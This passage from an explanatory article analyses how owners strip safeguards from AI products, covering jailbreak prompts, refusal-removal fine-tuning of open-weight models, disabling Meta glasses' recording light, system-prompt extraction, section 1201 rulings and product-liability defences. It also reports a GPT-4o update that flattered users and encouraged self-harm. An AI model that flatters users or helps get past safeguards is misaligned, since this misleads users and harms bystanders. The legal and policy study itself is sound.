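# Legal and technical responses to users stripping safeguards from consumer AI products

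## What the safeguards are and what removing them means

Consumer AI products include chatbots, image generators, voice assistants and glasses with a built-in camera and assistant. Most ship with safeguards, which are features meant to prevent harmful use or output. For example, a chatbot declines to explain how to build a bomb, and camera glasses show a light while recording. People who own such a device, or who download an AI model to their own computer, can often remove these features. Lawmakers, companies and researchers disagree about whether owners should be free to do so, and about who should pay if somebody gets hurt.

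The model is the part of the product that produces the answers. It is a program whose behaviour depends on an enormous set of numbers, called weights. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* likens them to knobs and dials in a machine. Training sets the weights, rather than programmers choosing them one by one. It adjusts the numbers slightly, again and again, while the model works through text or images.

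With a hosted model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, the company keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers only send requests and get answers back. With an open-weight model, the company publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and change, as OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek have done. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the British government commissioned and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led, puts the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, so people who download a model can get something close to the state of the art.

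### Where the safeguards sit

A developer can add a safeguard before training by filtering unwanted material out of the data. For example, leaving out pictures of nude people makes it harder for an image generator to produce fake intimate images of real people. Filtering also leaves less for someone who later tampers with the model to recover. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering makes models far more resistant to tampering than safeguards added after training do. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes from the research so far that filtering can work for whole fields of science or engineering but does not work for simpler tendencies such as toxicity. Filtering also makes the model less useful for legitimate work that needs the missing knowledge.

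Another safeguard, and the one most people know, is the model's refusal to answer certain requests. Developers train models to refuse through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples after a model has acquired its general abilities. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune a model for any purpose; a clinic might do it so the model can take medical notes. In refusal training, people show the model which requests to decline and rate its answers. This mostly leaves the knowledge in the weights and changes how the model responds to requests for it. Some harmful requests still get through, Michigan Public reports, while users complain about refusals of innocuous ones.

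Filters are programs separate from the model that check each request before the model receives it and each answer before the user sees it. A company that hosts a model can also monitor accounts and ban people who break its rules. Developers can publish filters alongside an open-weight model, but Casper and colleagues call them trivial to disable for anyone who has a copy of the model.

Devices add physical parts and software locks. Meta's AI glasses have a white light that blinks when the wearer takes a photo and keeps blinking throughout a video. The light's sole purpose, according to Meta's *Privacy, built in every pair*, is to let other people know. A software lock turns the camera off if the glasses detect that someone has covered, tampered with or destroyed the light. According to Road to VR's *Meta Closes Smart Glasses Privacy Loophole With New Camera-Killing Update*, an earlier version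 of the lock detected a covered light but not one the owner had physically disabled. Meta fixed this with a mandatory update in July 2026. A maker can also decide not to use its own safeguard. *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Meta executives have discussed leaving the light off in a prototype that would listen continuously and take a photo every few seconds.

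Some safeguards are written rules. Meta's terms of service prohibit wearers from tampering with the light or hiding it. Some model developers attach a licence that bans harmful uses. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which grew out of a 2024 workshop with the code-sharing site GitHub, includes such licences among its strategies but says that enforcing them may be hard. These rules can't block misuse as it happens, but they give the company grounds to close an account or go to court afterwards.

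It also matters whom a safeguard protects. A refusal to coach someone through self-harm protects the user, while the recording light on smart glasses protects bystanders, who never bought the product or agreed to any terms. An owner who disables the light removes other people's protection, so the owner's freedom is a weaker justification for doing so.

### Prompting, altering a device, altering the weights

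"Removing the safeguards" can describe three different acts. The mildest is wording a request so that the model breaks its rules, which engineers call a jailbreak. For example, a chatbot might refuse a request but answer it when the user rewrites it as a poem. There are many jailbreaks, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one project that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. A jailbreak doesn't change the product, so the next person who asks plainly still gets a refusal. A hosted provider that notices the trick can train the model against it for all users at once, though people then find new ones.

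Altering a device is a lasting change. 404 Media's *A $60 Mod to Meta's Ray-Bans Disables Its Privacy-Protecting Recording Light* describes a hobbyist who disables the light for a fee and has a growing list of customers. Each job changes only one pair of glasses, and the maker keeps some control over them as long as they receive updates. *Meta disables cameras on thousands of tampered smart glasses* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that Meta has shut off photo and video on those devices, which leaves their owners with "a pair of expensive Bluetooth headphones". Alex Himel, Meta's vice president of wearables, called the contest "a little bit of a cat and mouse game" and does not expect it to end. Switching off the filter around a downloaded model also belongs in this group, because the owner changes the surrounding software, not the model's weights.

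Altering the weights goes further. Somebody downloads an open-weight chatbot, changes its weights through fine-tuning or direct editing until it stops refusing, and uploads the result. A second person with no special skill can then download the altered model to a laptop and get answers to questions the original would have declined, without any trick in the wording. Because the change is part of the file, every copy carries it, and copies are easy to make. According to a count Michigan Public published in 2026, Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, listed over 6,000 models that had lost their refusals through one popular editing method.

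Nobody can recall copies of an open-weight model once people have downloaded them. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month. Hosting sites can delete their own copies, which deters casual users, but anyone who has already saved the file still has it.

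Users can also remove safeguards by accident. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning with harmless aims brought out harmful behaviour in models that were fairly safe at release. A firm that adapts a model for legal drafting may strip some of its refusals without noticing. This can happen to hosted models as well as downloaded ones, because some providers let customers fine-tune the models they host. In that case, the provider still holds the altered weights and can withdraw them.

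### Who stands between the developer and the injured person

One company does nearly everything for a hosted chatbot, while an open-weight model involves more parties, often in several countries. The model developer trains and tests the model and decides whether to publish it. A device maker or app company builds it into a product and chooses which cameras, files and tools the model can access. The person who alters the model may be a hobbyist working under a pseudonym.

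A hosting site then stores the altered copy and helps others find it. Taha (2026), in *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal*, reports that Hugging Face, one such site, has more than 18 million users and that Nvidia agreed to buy it in September 2026. Its content policy bans models designed to break into or disrupt computer systems. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, points out that it is unclear whether the ban covers a model that merely lacks refusals, because the site took down one altered model whose creator openly marketed it for cyberattacks but left similar ones up. The next party is the user who types the request, and the last is the injured third party, such as the owner of a hacked computer or a passer-by filmed in secret.

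In the 2026 essay *Responsibility follows control*, Dries Buytaert, the programmer who founded the web publishing system Drupal, proposes holding people responsible for the choices they controlled. Developers would answer for testing and release, product builders for permissions, distributors for the origin and integrity of the files they pass on, and users for deliberate misuse. The essay says little about an intermediary who only removes a model's refusals. It also accepts that several people may share responsibility for one incident, but leaves open how to divide it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is unclear who should be accountable when somebody modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes.

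### The legal terms

Product liability is the law that makes manufacturers and sellers pay for injuries that defective products cause. IEEE's *Product Liability* divides defects into three categories. A design defect affects every unit because the plan is unsafe. A manufacturing defect affects a unit that departs from the plan, such as a pair of glasses that leaves the factory with a recording light that doesn't work. A warning defect is the maker's failure to warn people, for instance that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals.

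An injured person often does not have to prove that anyone was careless, a rule known as strict liability. VCU Pressbooks' *Product Liability* justifies the rule on the grounds that certain products endanger people however much care goes into preventing injury, and that the people they hurt should have some way to get compensation. A negligence claim does require proof of carelessness. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, courts look for a duty to take care towards people the defendant could foresee harming, a failure to meet that duty, and damage that resulted from the failure. EBSCO includes bystanders among those who can bring a product liability claim, and a person injured by an altered product may never have touched it.

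It is unsettled how far any of this applies to AI. Courts have traditionally reserved product liability for tangible goods and often treated software as a service, so Weil's *Litigation Trends 2025* calls whether AI is a product a threshold question. A pair of glasses is clearly a product, but a downloaded file of weights may not be. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes a US bill that would bring AI systems under product liability and make those who deploy them liable for substantially modifying or intentionally misusing them.

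A substantial modification is a change after sale that is large enough to shift legal duties or liability, though the test differs from one law to another. The Florida Bar lists it as a manufacturer's defence when the plaintiff altered the product after it left the maker's control and the alteration caused the injury. This defence fits an owner injured by their own tampering better than a case in which one person altered the model, another used it and a third was harmed. Plaintiffs can also argue that the modification was foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable maker should have expected it. The maker will struggle to dispute this when a hobbyist advertises the removal of a recording light for $60.

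In copyright law, an access control is a technical lock that a person must open to reach a protected work, such as the software inside a device. Opening the lock can be a legal problem in itself, whatever the person does next. An open-weight model has no obvious lock of this kind, because its developer has published the weights. The model may be trained to refuse some requests, but those refusals do not block access to the weights.

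### Five positions

People have drawn five conclusions about what should follow when somebody removes a safeguard, and many hold more than one of them.

1. Owners may modify what they own, safeguards included, and the law should step in only when they use the result to hurt someone.
2. Whoever removes a safeguard should answer for the harm that the removal makes possible.
3. Makers should expect removal, plan for it in the design, and pay when they have not.
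4. Governments and hosting sites should restrict the tools that strip safeguards and the altered models that come out of them.
5. Developers should put safeguards where users cannot reach them, above all by keeping the most capable models on their own servers.

Much of the disagreement is about facts. If few people remove safeguards and little harm follows, restrictions on removal tools look excessive. If safeguards inside an open-weight model could survive determined tampering, courts could fairly expect makers to build them. If they cannot, a duty to plan for removal is close to a duty not to publish weights. Whether the defendant can pay also matters, because an injured person may recover nothing from an anonymous hobbyist.

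Some disagreement about removing safeguards would remain even with better facts. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool that strips refusals from models, complained to the US radio network NPR that a "very small set of entities" now decides what is acceptable. Someone who shares that worry may accept a good deal of misuse if removing safeguards spreads that power more widely.

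## The case for owners who modify what they own

Someone who buys a lamp can rewire it without asking the manufacturer, and people who defend modification see no reason to treat a smart speaker differently because it runs software. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group that has campaigned on this for years, wants people to be able to adapt a device even in ways the manufacturer dislikes. In 2018 it complained that copyright law gave manufacturers, technology companies and film studios "outsized control over the products we own". Software Freedom Conservancy's *Freedom for Hacking!!1* (2026) makes a similar complaint about "overreaching restraints" on people's "digital autonomy".

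The argument is easiest to accept when a machine is broken and only its manufacturer can open the software. *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026) describes how locks kept Trimedx, a company that services hospital equipment, from the software keys it needed for a repair. It could either accept the manufacturer's servicing "at inflated costs" or leave the device out of use. AMT Imaging Solutions, another independent repairer, warned that patients face longer delays when hospitals lose a competing service. Such locks let a manufacturer decide who may compete to repair a machine it has already sold.

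People who can open a device can also check it for security flaws without the manufacturer's consent. Something similar is true of AI models. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) quotes research which found that independent safety testing had concentrated on Meta's open-weight models, because researchers could attack them on their own computers. A researcher who runs the same attacks on a hosted model may lose their account.

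Weidmann, the developer who objects to a few companies deciding what is acceptable, regards a model as a tool. On this view, a model that refuses is like a word processor that won't type certain sentences. The law can punish someone who types and sends a threat, and nobody expects the word processor to have prevented it.

### How section 1201 works

In the United States, the main legal obstacle to modifying a device is section 1201 of copyright law. Congress added it in 1998, as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), because digital technology had made perfect copies cheap and piracy easy. The section protects the digital locks that copyright owners put on their works. Software counts as a copyrighted work, so the section also covers the locks on tractors, televisions and speakers.

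The basic rule is that nobody may "circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access to" a copyrighted work. Circumventing a measure means avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing it without the copyright owner's authority, for example by decrypting an encrypted file. A measure effectively controls access if, in its ordinary operation, people can get at the work only by using information (typically a password), a process or a treatment with the copyright owner's authority.

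Section 1201 separately bans dealing in technologies, products, services or devices whose main purpose is to get past an access control. It also bans dealing in tools that defeat copy controls, which stop people from copying a work they can already access.

Congress wrote some permanent exceptions into the statute, including ones for reverse engineering, encryption research and security testing. It also created a process for temporary exemptions, in case the ban blocked lawful uses it had not foreseen. Every three years the Register of Copyrights takes petitions and evidence, consults the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), and recommends which exemptions to grant to the Librarian of Congress, who decides. Petitioners must show that the ban is more likely than not to interfere with a lawful use over the next three years. Inconvenience isn't enough, and the harm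 must come from section 1201 itself. The number of exemptions grew from two in the first round, in 2000, to more than two dozen in 2024.

These temporary exemptions lift only the ban on circumvention. The Librarian cannot lift the bans on supplying tools, or release anyone from a contract or another law. An owner may therefore be allowed to open a lock while a company that sells a tool for opening it is breaking the law, which matters a great deal to anyone who can't write their own software. The bans on supplying tools also cover services, so a technician who opens locks for a fee is in a weaker position than an owner who does it at home.

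EFF calls the exemption process an unreasonable way to get permission "for each kind of device", and it has also challenged the statute as an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected a broad version of that challenge in *Green v. Department of Justice* in 2024, so owners still have to rely on the exemptions.

### What owners of speakers and glasses may do

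One exemption EFF won in 2018 covers voice assistants such as the Amazon Echo. The current text, in the U.S. Copyright Office's *§ 201.40 Exemptions to prohibition against circumvention*, lets an owner break a digital lock only to get lawfully obtained applications to work with the device or "to permit removal of software from the device". The owner may not do so to gain access to other copyrighted works. The device must take input mainly by voice, be able to run a wide variety of programs, and be meant for installation in a home or office.

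The text has no exception for safety software. If a speaker came with a separate program that blocked adult material, an owner who broke a lock to uninstall it would seem to fit the wording exactly. The exemption would be harder to apply to an owner who rewrote part of the main program so that a light no longer showed when the microphone was on. That owner is changing how the remaining software behaves, rather than running or removing an application. One could argue that deleting a few lines of code is still removal of software, but this reading is strained because the exemption emphasizes applications.

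The exemption may not matter for refusals, the safeguard most people associate with AI. Many assistants send the user's request to a model on the company's servers, and that model produces the refusals. The owner can replace every program on the speaker without changing which requests the model refuses.

Camera glasses don't qualify as voice assistants under this definition, because people don't install them in a home or office. A neighbouring exemption for smartphones and portable computers might apply, since it includes wearable devices. But the device must be designed mainly to run a wide variety of programs, and a manufacturer could argue that camera glasses with a built-in assistant aren't.

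A wider exemption for repairing consumer devices would cover most glasses. The regulation defines repair as restoring a device to working "in accordance with its original specifications" and any changes to those specifications authorised for the device. An owner could use the exemption to fix a broken recording light, but disabling a working light would not restore the original specifications. The rule for game consoles is stricter because the person repairing one must also restore any lock they disabled during the repair.

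Vehicle owners have more freedom because they may break a lock for "diagnosis, repair, or lawful modification", although the exemption is no defence to violations of environmental or transport rules, such as those against devices that defeat emission controls. In the 2018 round, EFF asked for a similar freedom to modify digital devices in general, but the Copyright Office refused. Federal law therefore lets owners of most consumer electronics break a lock to repair a device but not to modify it.

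Owners can remove some safeguards without bypassing a software lock, for example by physically destroying the recording light on a pair of glasses. Section 1201 becomes relevant if the glasses then shut off the camera, as Meta's now do, and the owner breaks into the protected software to turn it back on. Even then, the owner could argue that the lock controls the camera rather than access to a copyrighted work.

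### The 2024 ruling on AI research

The Copyright Office has considered AI safeguards directly once, after Jonathan Weiss petitioned in 2023 for an exemption that would let researchers bypass the safeguards on generative AI models to study bias. The security company HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council and a group of academics supported the exemption and wanted it to cover other harmful outputs too. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of such research. The opponents included an app industry association and the bodies that license the encryption on DVDs and Blu-ray discs, which feared that the exemption would spread to disc players with AI features.

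In October 2024 the Register recommended refusing the exemption, and the Librarian adopted her recommendations in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). Her main reason was that the researchers didn't appear to be breaking section 1201. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes Suzy Wilson, the Office's general counsel, as saying that the research "simply is not within the scope of 1201".

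The researchers had named three obstacles on hosted services. One was the account requirement, which a researcher might get around after a ban by opening a new account or borrowing a colleague's. Most of the district courts that had considered the question had held that entering valid credentials is not circumvention, even when the person has no permission to use them, and the Register agreed. Another obstacle was the limit on how many requests a user can send in a given time. Researchers got around it largely by waiting longer between requests, which looked to the Register more like obeying the limit than breaking it.

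The third obstacle was the safeguards, which the Register sorted into filters, hidden instructions the company adds to a user's prompt, and training that changes the model's behaviour. She concluded that none of them effectively controls access to a work. Anyone with an account can use the system, and a "near infinite variety of prompts" gets through the filters and produces an answer. The boundary between allowed and forbidden prompts is also blurred. In one test in the record, filters blocked 97 to 99 percent of harmful requests but also 2 to 5 percent of helpful ones. In another, OpenAI's filters missed 60 percent of phishing material even though nobody had tried to trick them.

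The Register added that a jailbreak prompt would probably not count as circumvention even if the safeguards did control access. The system processes the prompt like any other, and the record contained no evidence that the prompt disables or damages the safeguard. If the company punishes the user, it does so by enforcing its terms of service.

NTIA agreed with nearly all of this but made an exception for one kind of jailbreak. Companies often train a model not to reveal the hidden instructions it runs on. In NTIA's view, a researcher who uses a jailbreak to make the model print them has circumvented a measure that controls access to that text. This argument is stronger than the general one because the user could not otherwise read the hidden text, much like a locked document. The Register was not persuaded. She also declined NTIA's request to interpret the existing security research exemption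 to cover some bias research, partly because nobody had petitioned for that.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law called the Office's reasoning good news for people who test AI systems, and the lack of an exemption bad news. If a company threatens researchers under section 1201, they can now cite that reasoning, but they may still face a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, and can still lose their accounts. The image generator Midjourney banned a researcher who had shown that it reproduced images from films. When he opened two more accounts to finish the work, Midjourney banned those too and kept the subscription fees. An exemption from copyright law would not have helped him, because Midjourney owned the servers.

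### Whether altering downloaded weights opens a lock

The 2024 ruling did not settle what people may do to a model on their own computer. The Register limited her analysis to hosted systems because the petitioners cited research on downloadable models such as Meta's Llama 2 but no case in which the law had hindered that research. She did comment briefly on fine-tuning, writing that a model's earlier safety training is "unlikely to be an effective control", partly because people can weaken it by accident while fine-tuning for a harmless purpose.

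The reasoning fits downloaded weights even better than hosted models, because the developer has already published the weights and removing the refusals gives no further access. The film-disc licensing bodies had made much the same point about hosted models when they opposed the exemption, arguing that getting past a guardrail gives no more access to the underlying copyrighted work.

A company bringing a section 1201 claim over altered weights would also need to show that the weights are a copyrighted work, which the Register described as an open question, and that the person acted without the copyright owner's authority. OpenAI could hardly show a lack of authority for gpt-oss-120b, because it released the model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows people to modify what they download and share the result.

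If refusals are not access controls, the ban on supplying tools that defeat access controls does not cover refusal-stripping software either. Whether refusals are copy controls is less clear. Some models refuse to print the full text of a novel or a song, and a publisher might argue that this protects its exclusive right to reproduce the work. The triennial process doesn't deal with copy controls, so the Register had no reason to consider the point. A tool that strips all refusals would also remove the refusal to print these works, though its developer could reply that copying novels is not the tool's purpose.

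If a phone maker stores an encrypted model on its phones, an owner who wants to change the model must first decrypt it, and section 1201 gives decryption as an example of circumvention. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law thinks the section probably still forbids breaking encryption for AI research unrelated to security. An owner who only wanted a more compliant assistant would have no better claim to an exemption.

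The Register's view is also only an agency's, stated cautiously and on a thin record, and a court could disagree. If that view holds, someone who breaks into their own speaker's software faces more legal risk under section 1201 than someone who strips a model's refusals and shares the modified file with thousands of people. Section 1201 is a copyright law that protects digital locks, so the legal risk it creates need not match the danger to safety.

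### The 2027 cycle and the medical device case

On October 28, 2026, the U.S. Copyright Office published a notice of proposed rules for the next round of exemptions, summarised in its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). The Office had received 43 petitions to renew existing exemptions, and the Register intends to recommend renewing all of them except the one for repairing medical devices. The voice-assistant and consumer-repair exemptions should therefore continue from October 2027 to October 2030.

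The Office sorted the requests for new or wider exemptions, and the disputed medical one, into ten classes. Supporters must submit their evidence by December 7, 2026, and opponents by February 22, 2027. Replies are due on March 22. According to Gayed, the classes include captioning, disc playback, video games and a broad repair class. Another would let owners bypass the locks on smart televisions to remove the software that identifies what they are watching. That request is a useful test of the ownership argument because the manufacturer's feature works against the person who bought the device, and removing it leaves no one else less protected.

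The medical exemption lets hospitals and independent technicians open the software of devices such as scanners to diagnose, maintain or repair them. Two manufacturers' trade associations sued over it in 2022, but the D.C. Circuit upheld the exemption on September 1, 2026, in an opinion reproduced in Law.co's *Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance v. Library of Congress* (2026). The dispute was about fair use, the doctrine that allows some unlicensed uses of copyrighted works. The court found that the Librarian of Congress had reasonably concluded that repairers use the software for a new purpose, that the software is functional rather than expressive, and that repair does not damage its market.

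The decision gives owners some support. The manufacturers complained that independent technicians were taking their repair business, and the court replied that copyright protects the market for the software, not the market for servicing the machine. The technicians' fees didn't matter either, because customers were paying for labour and skill rather than copies of the software.

The decision helps much less with removing safeguards. The court thought the repairers' use was new because it turned "nonfunctional" machines into "functional" ones, and an owner who disables a safeguard on a working device can't make that argument. The owner might have another fair use argument, since changing a program for private use need not harm anyone's sales, but this case wouldn't support it. The court was also reviewing whether the Librarian had acted reasonably, which is an easier test to pass than if the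 court had decided the copyright question afresh.

Eight weeks after the manufacturers lost, the Copyright Office reopened the matter. The court had faulted the manufacturers for not showing that repair software exists separately from the software that runs the machine. AdvaMed, one of the two associations, has now given the Office sworn statements from device executives that servicing software is a different work protected by different digital locks, and that manufacturers license and sell servicing materials separately. The Office thought the statements might "cast uncertainty" on its earlier findings, so it will hear the whole question again as part of the repair class.

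EFF objects to temporary permission because a hospital can win in the rulemaking, win again in court and still have to argue the same point three years later. The Copyright Office, which runs the rulemaking, may also change. In June 2026 the House of Representatives passed H.R. 6028, a bill to reorganise legislative-branch agencies. Mullin (2026), in *Congress Just Rushed Through a Disastrous Copyright Office Overhaul*, argues that the bill would fundamentally change the Office.

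### Repair laws

A section 1201 exemption allows owners to open a lock, but they have to work out how to do it. Repair laws go further and require the manufacturer to help, usually by selling parts and tools and providing instructions. California's Right to Repair Act covers most consumer electronics and appliances that cost $50 or more. For products that cost at least $100, manufacturers must keep supplying parts, tools and instructions for seven years after they stop making the model. Oregon's 2024 law also restricts parts pairing, in which software ties a component to one device so that a replacement won't work properly.

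These laws include exceptions for security. California does not require manufacturers to provide anything that would override an owner's anti-theft lock without that owner's permission. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Digital Fair Repair Act in December 2022 after legislators agreed to drop a requirement that manufacturers supply passwords and other means of overriding security features. Both laws therefore offer little support to an owner who wants the manufacturer's help in switching off a safeguard.

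The European Union's Directive 2024/1799, which member states had to apply from July 31, 2026, requires manufacturers to repair certain goods after the legal guarantee has run out. The list adopted in 2024 includes phones, tablets and washing machines but not smart speakers or camera glasses. Manufacturers may not use software or hardware to obstruct repair unless "legitimate and objective factors", such as protecting intellectual property, justify it. EU law defines repair as returning a defective product to a condition in which it fulfils its intended purpose. If a recording light is partly meant to warn bystanders, camera glasses without one are closer to defective than repaired.

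The same distinction appears in the long dispute over Deere tractors. The Federal Trade Commission sued the company in January 2025, alleging that Deere reserved its only fully capable repair software for its dealers, forcing farmers to pay dealers' prices. The case, which ended in a settlement, was about competition in repair. Two years before the lawsuit, Deere had promised the American Farm Bureau Federation that it would give farmers better access to tools and information. That agreement let Deere ensure that nobody used the access to override safety features or emission controls, or to change a machine's power.

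Repair campaigners have often made progress by accepting this distinction between repair and modification, which reassures legislators that a farmer who wants to replace a sensor isn't asking to disable the brakes. Their political success is therefore poor evidence of support for a right to modify. EFF wants both rights but has mostly won the right to repair.

### Safeguards that protect other people

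Even someone who accepts the whole case for repair can object that it gives owners no right to remove safeguards that protect other people. Owners can waive only the warnings meant for themselves. The recording light on smart glasses is meant for the people around the wearer, and a stranger on a train has no way of knowing that it no longer works.

Defenders of modification can answer that copyright law is a bad way to protect strangers from being secretly filmed. Section 1201 protects a lock regardless of its purpose, so it covers software that tracks what people watch on television as well as software that guards a recording light. It also leaves the manufacturer free to remove the safeguard, as Meta's executives have reportedly considered doing with the light on one prototype. A privacy law against secret filming would protect strangers from both the manufacturer and the owner, and it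 would also apply to hidden cameras that never had a light.

This is a good argument against relying on section 1201, but it doesn't show that owners should be free to disable the light. A law against secret filming works only if somebody finds out about the filming, and the light is there because people otherwise wouldn't. Leaving owners alone until they cause harm works better for harms that victims notice, such as a crash or a theft, than for covert recording. A legislature could reasonably ban disabling recording lights while leaving owners free to change nearly everything else about their glasses.

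Altered models raise a different problem because one person's change can reach many others. Ownership gives someone who downloads a model a fair claim to change that copy and run it at home, where its refusals might get in the way of a crime novel or a security test, but no obvious claim to publish the altered file for anyone to use, including people who want it for fraud. Weidmann's argument about power does support publishing. Few people can strip a model's refusals themselves, so without published versions, companies would still decide what everyone else's model may discuss. The case for publishing therefore has to rest on free expression and distrust of concentrated power. Those are serious reasons, but unlike a person's claim to their own property, they have to be weighed against what strangers do with the file.

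## The case for holding the person who removes a safeguard responsible

Many people who defend an owner's right to modify a product accept that the owner should be responsible for the consequences. A woodworker may take the guard off a table saw, but if a visitor then loses a finger, few people would blame the saw's manufacturer. Under the same view, hobbyists may remove a model's refusals but should be liable if the modified model helps to hurt somebody.

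The argument starts from what the remover chose and knew. A person who runs a tool built to strip refusals wants the refusals gone, and the hobbyist who charges $60 to disable the recording light on Meta's glasses knows what the light is for. The manufacturer sold a product with a working safeguard. It may never learn that someone removed the safeguard, and it can't restore the safeguard on a downloaded model.

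Insurance is another reason to hold the remover responsible. A company that has to pay for injuries covers the cost through its prices or an insurance policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a product it can test, but nobody can test in advance every version that strangers will make. If manufacturers had to cover those versions too, customers who never modified their glasses would pay for injuries caused by modified ones. The developer of a free open-weight model has no price to raise, so it might stop publishing weights. The remover can avoid liability by leaving the safeguard in place.

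This reasoning applies better to some people who remove safeguards than to others. A firm that fine-tunes a model for legal drafting and inadvertently loses some refusals did not choose the risk or know about it. Someone who strips a model's safeguards and publishes it did choose the risk, but is not the last person in control, because a user still has to type the harmful request. The case against the publisher therefore has to rest on choice and knowledge, as it would against a shop that removed the guards from its saws before selling them.

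### Machine guards in American courts

US courts have dealt with this argument for decades in cases about factory machines. They developed the modification defence, which releases a manufacturer from liability when someone else's change to the product caused the injury. An influential example is the New York Court of Appeals' decision in *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Division of Package Machinery Co* (1980).

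In October 1971, a plastic moulding machine caught the hand of Gerald Robinson, a 17-year-old who had worked at Plastic Jewel Parts for about three weeks. Reed-Prentice had built the machine with a metal gate that covered the moulds and electrical interlocks that stopped it from running while the gate was open. Plastic Jewel wanted to mould beads onto a continuous nylon cord, which the gate made impossible, so the company cut a hole of about 6 by 14 inches in the gate's window to let the beads through. The machine still ran only with the gate closed, but a hand could now reach the moulds through the hole.

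Reed-Prentice knew about the holes, which its representatives had seen in other machines at the plant, and it had refused in writing to change the gate. A jury found for Robinson and assigned 40 percent of the liability to Reed-Prentice and the rest to Plastic Jewel. The Court of Appeals, New York's highest court, reversed. It held that a manufacturer must sell a product that is safe at the time of sale, but is not responsible when somebody later destroys a key safety feature, "however foreseeable that modification may have been". Judge Fuchsberg dissented. He wrote that Reed-Prentice had sold the machine for $28,000 knowing that the customer could not use it without cutting the hole. He added that a $200 control would have stopped the machine unless both of the operator's hands were on the control's buttons.

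The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reached the same result under Missouri law in *Jones v. Ryobi* (1994). Jennifer Jones operated a small printing press that came with a plastic guard and a switch that shut the press off when anyone opened the guard. Somebody had removed the guard and disabled the switch, which saved a few seconds whenever the operator adjusted the wheels that eject the paper. Jones knew this was dangerous, but she feared her employer would fire her if she stopped the press each time. A noise startled her during an adjustment, and the press crushed her left hand.

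Missouri law required Jones to show that nobody had modified the press in a way that could have caused her injury, and her own evidence showed that someone had. She couldn't prove who had removed the guard, but it was clearly not the manufacturer or the distributor, and the court thought that was enough. An AI developer could make the same argument about a model that an anonymous person had altered. Evidence that the removal was common didn't help Jones either. According to the dissenting judge, a former distributor's representative testified that nearly 98 percent of the machines he saw were missing their safety covers.

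Taken together, the two decisions release a manufacturer when four things are true:

1. The product was reasonably safe when it left the manufacturer.
2. Somebody other than the manufacturer or seller changed it afterwards.
3. The change was substantial, for example because it disabled an important safety feature.
4. The change caused the injury.

Some states have written the defence into statute. The New York court cited two such statutes, section 12-683 of Arizona's code and section 9-1-32 of Rhode Island's. Rhode Island's protects the manufacturer if a later alteration was a substantial cause of the injury. Arizona's protects it only if the alteration was not reasonably foreseeable, so Reed-Prentice might well have lost there. People who would hold makers responsible disagree with *Robinson* mainly over whether a manufacturer should have to plan for changes it can foresee.

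Even New York does not release every manufacturer whose customer removes a safety feature. In a later order, its courts noted an exception for products that the manufacturer deliberately built to permit or encourage use without the feature. The condition of the safeguard also matters. In *Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc* (2014), years of use had damaged a post-hole digger's plastic safety shield beyond repair. The owner took it off, and the machine's driveline later caught Jessica Bowers and severely injured her. The distributor and the seller relied on the modification defence, and the Court of Appeals ruled against them. A product's age alone does not weaken the defence. In *Lovelace v Ametek Inc* (1985), the New York Appellate Division held that the maker of a 60-year-old extractor was not responsible for tampering with its locks, even if the tampering was foreseeable.

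### Applying the defence to glasses and models

Camera glasses fit the four-part test fairly well. The recording light works when Meta ships the glasses, someone outside the company disables it, and the light is what warns bystanders. Causation might still be hard to prove, because the person filmed would have to show that they would have noticed a working light and moved away or objected.

The New York court's reasoning is harder to apply to an altered AI model. The court stressed that Reed-Prentice's gate, left intact, would have made Robinson's accident "an impossibility". Refusals don't give that kind of protection, because people get past them with jailbreaks. If the original model would have given the same harmful answer to a reworded question, an injured person can argue that removing the refusals made no difference. The developer can reply that most people who ask a harmful question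 don't know how to reword it, and that a safeguard still counts even if some people can get around it. A court would need evidence of how often the original model refused such requests.

The comparison with the worn-out shield is also a problem for developers. If a model stops refusing harmful requests when a clinic fine-tunes it for note-taking, the safeguard has failed during a use that the developer expected and probably encouraged. That looks more like the shield in *Hoover* than the gate in *Robinson*, whereas deliberately stripping a safeguard is much closer to cutting a hole in the gate.

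The larger limitation is that the defence releases the manufacturer without making the remover compensate the victim. Robinson could not sue his employer because workers' compensation law generally bars such lawsuits, and the court accepted that an injured person may have no claim against the party that made the machine dangerous. That bar would probably not apply to somebody hurt through an altered model, who is unlikely to be the remover's employee. But they would still need to find the remover and win a negligence claim, and the remover could argue that the user's crime, not the altered model, caused the harm. Even if the claim succeeded, the victim would recover little if the remover could not pay.

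### The European directive on defective products

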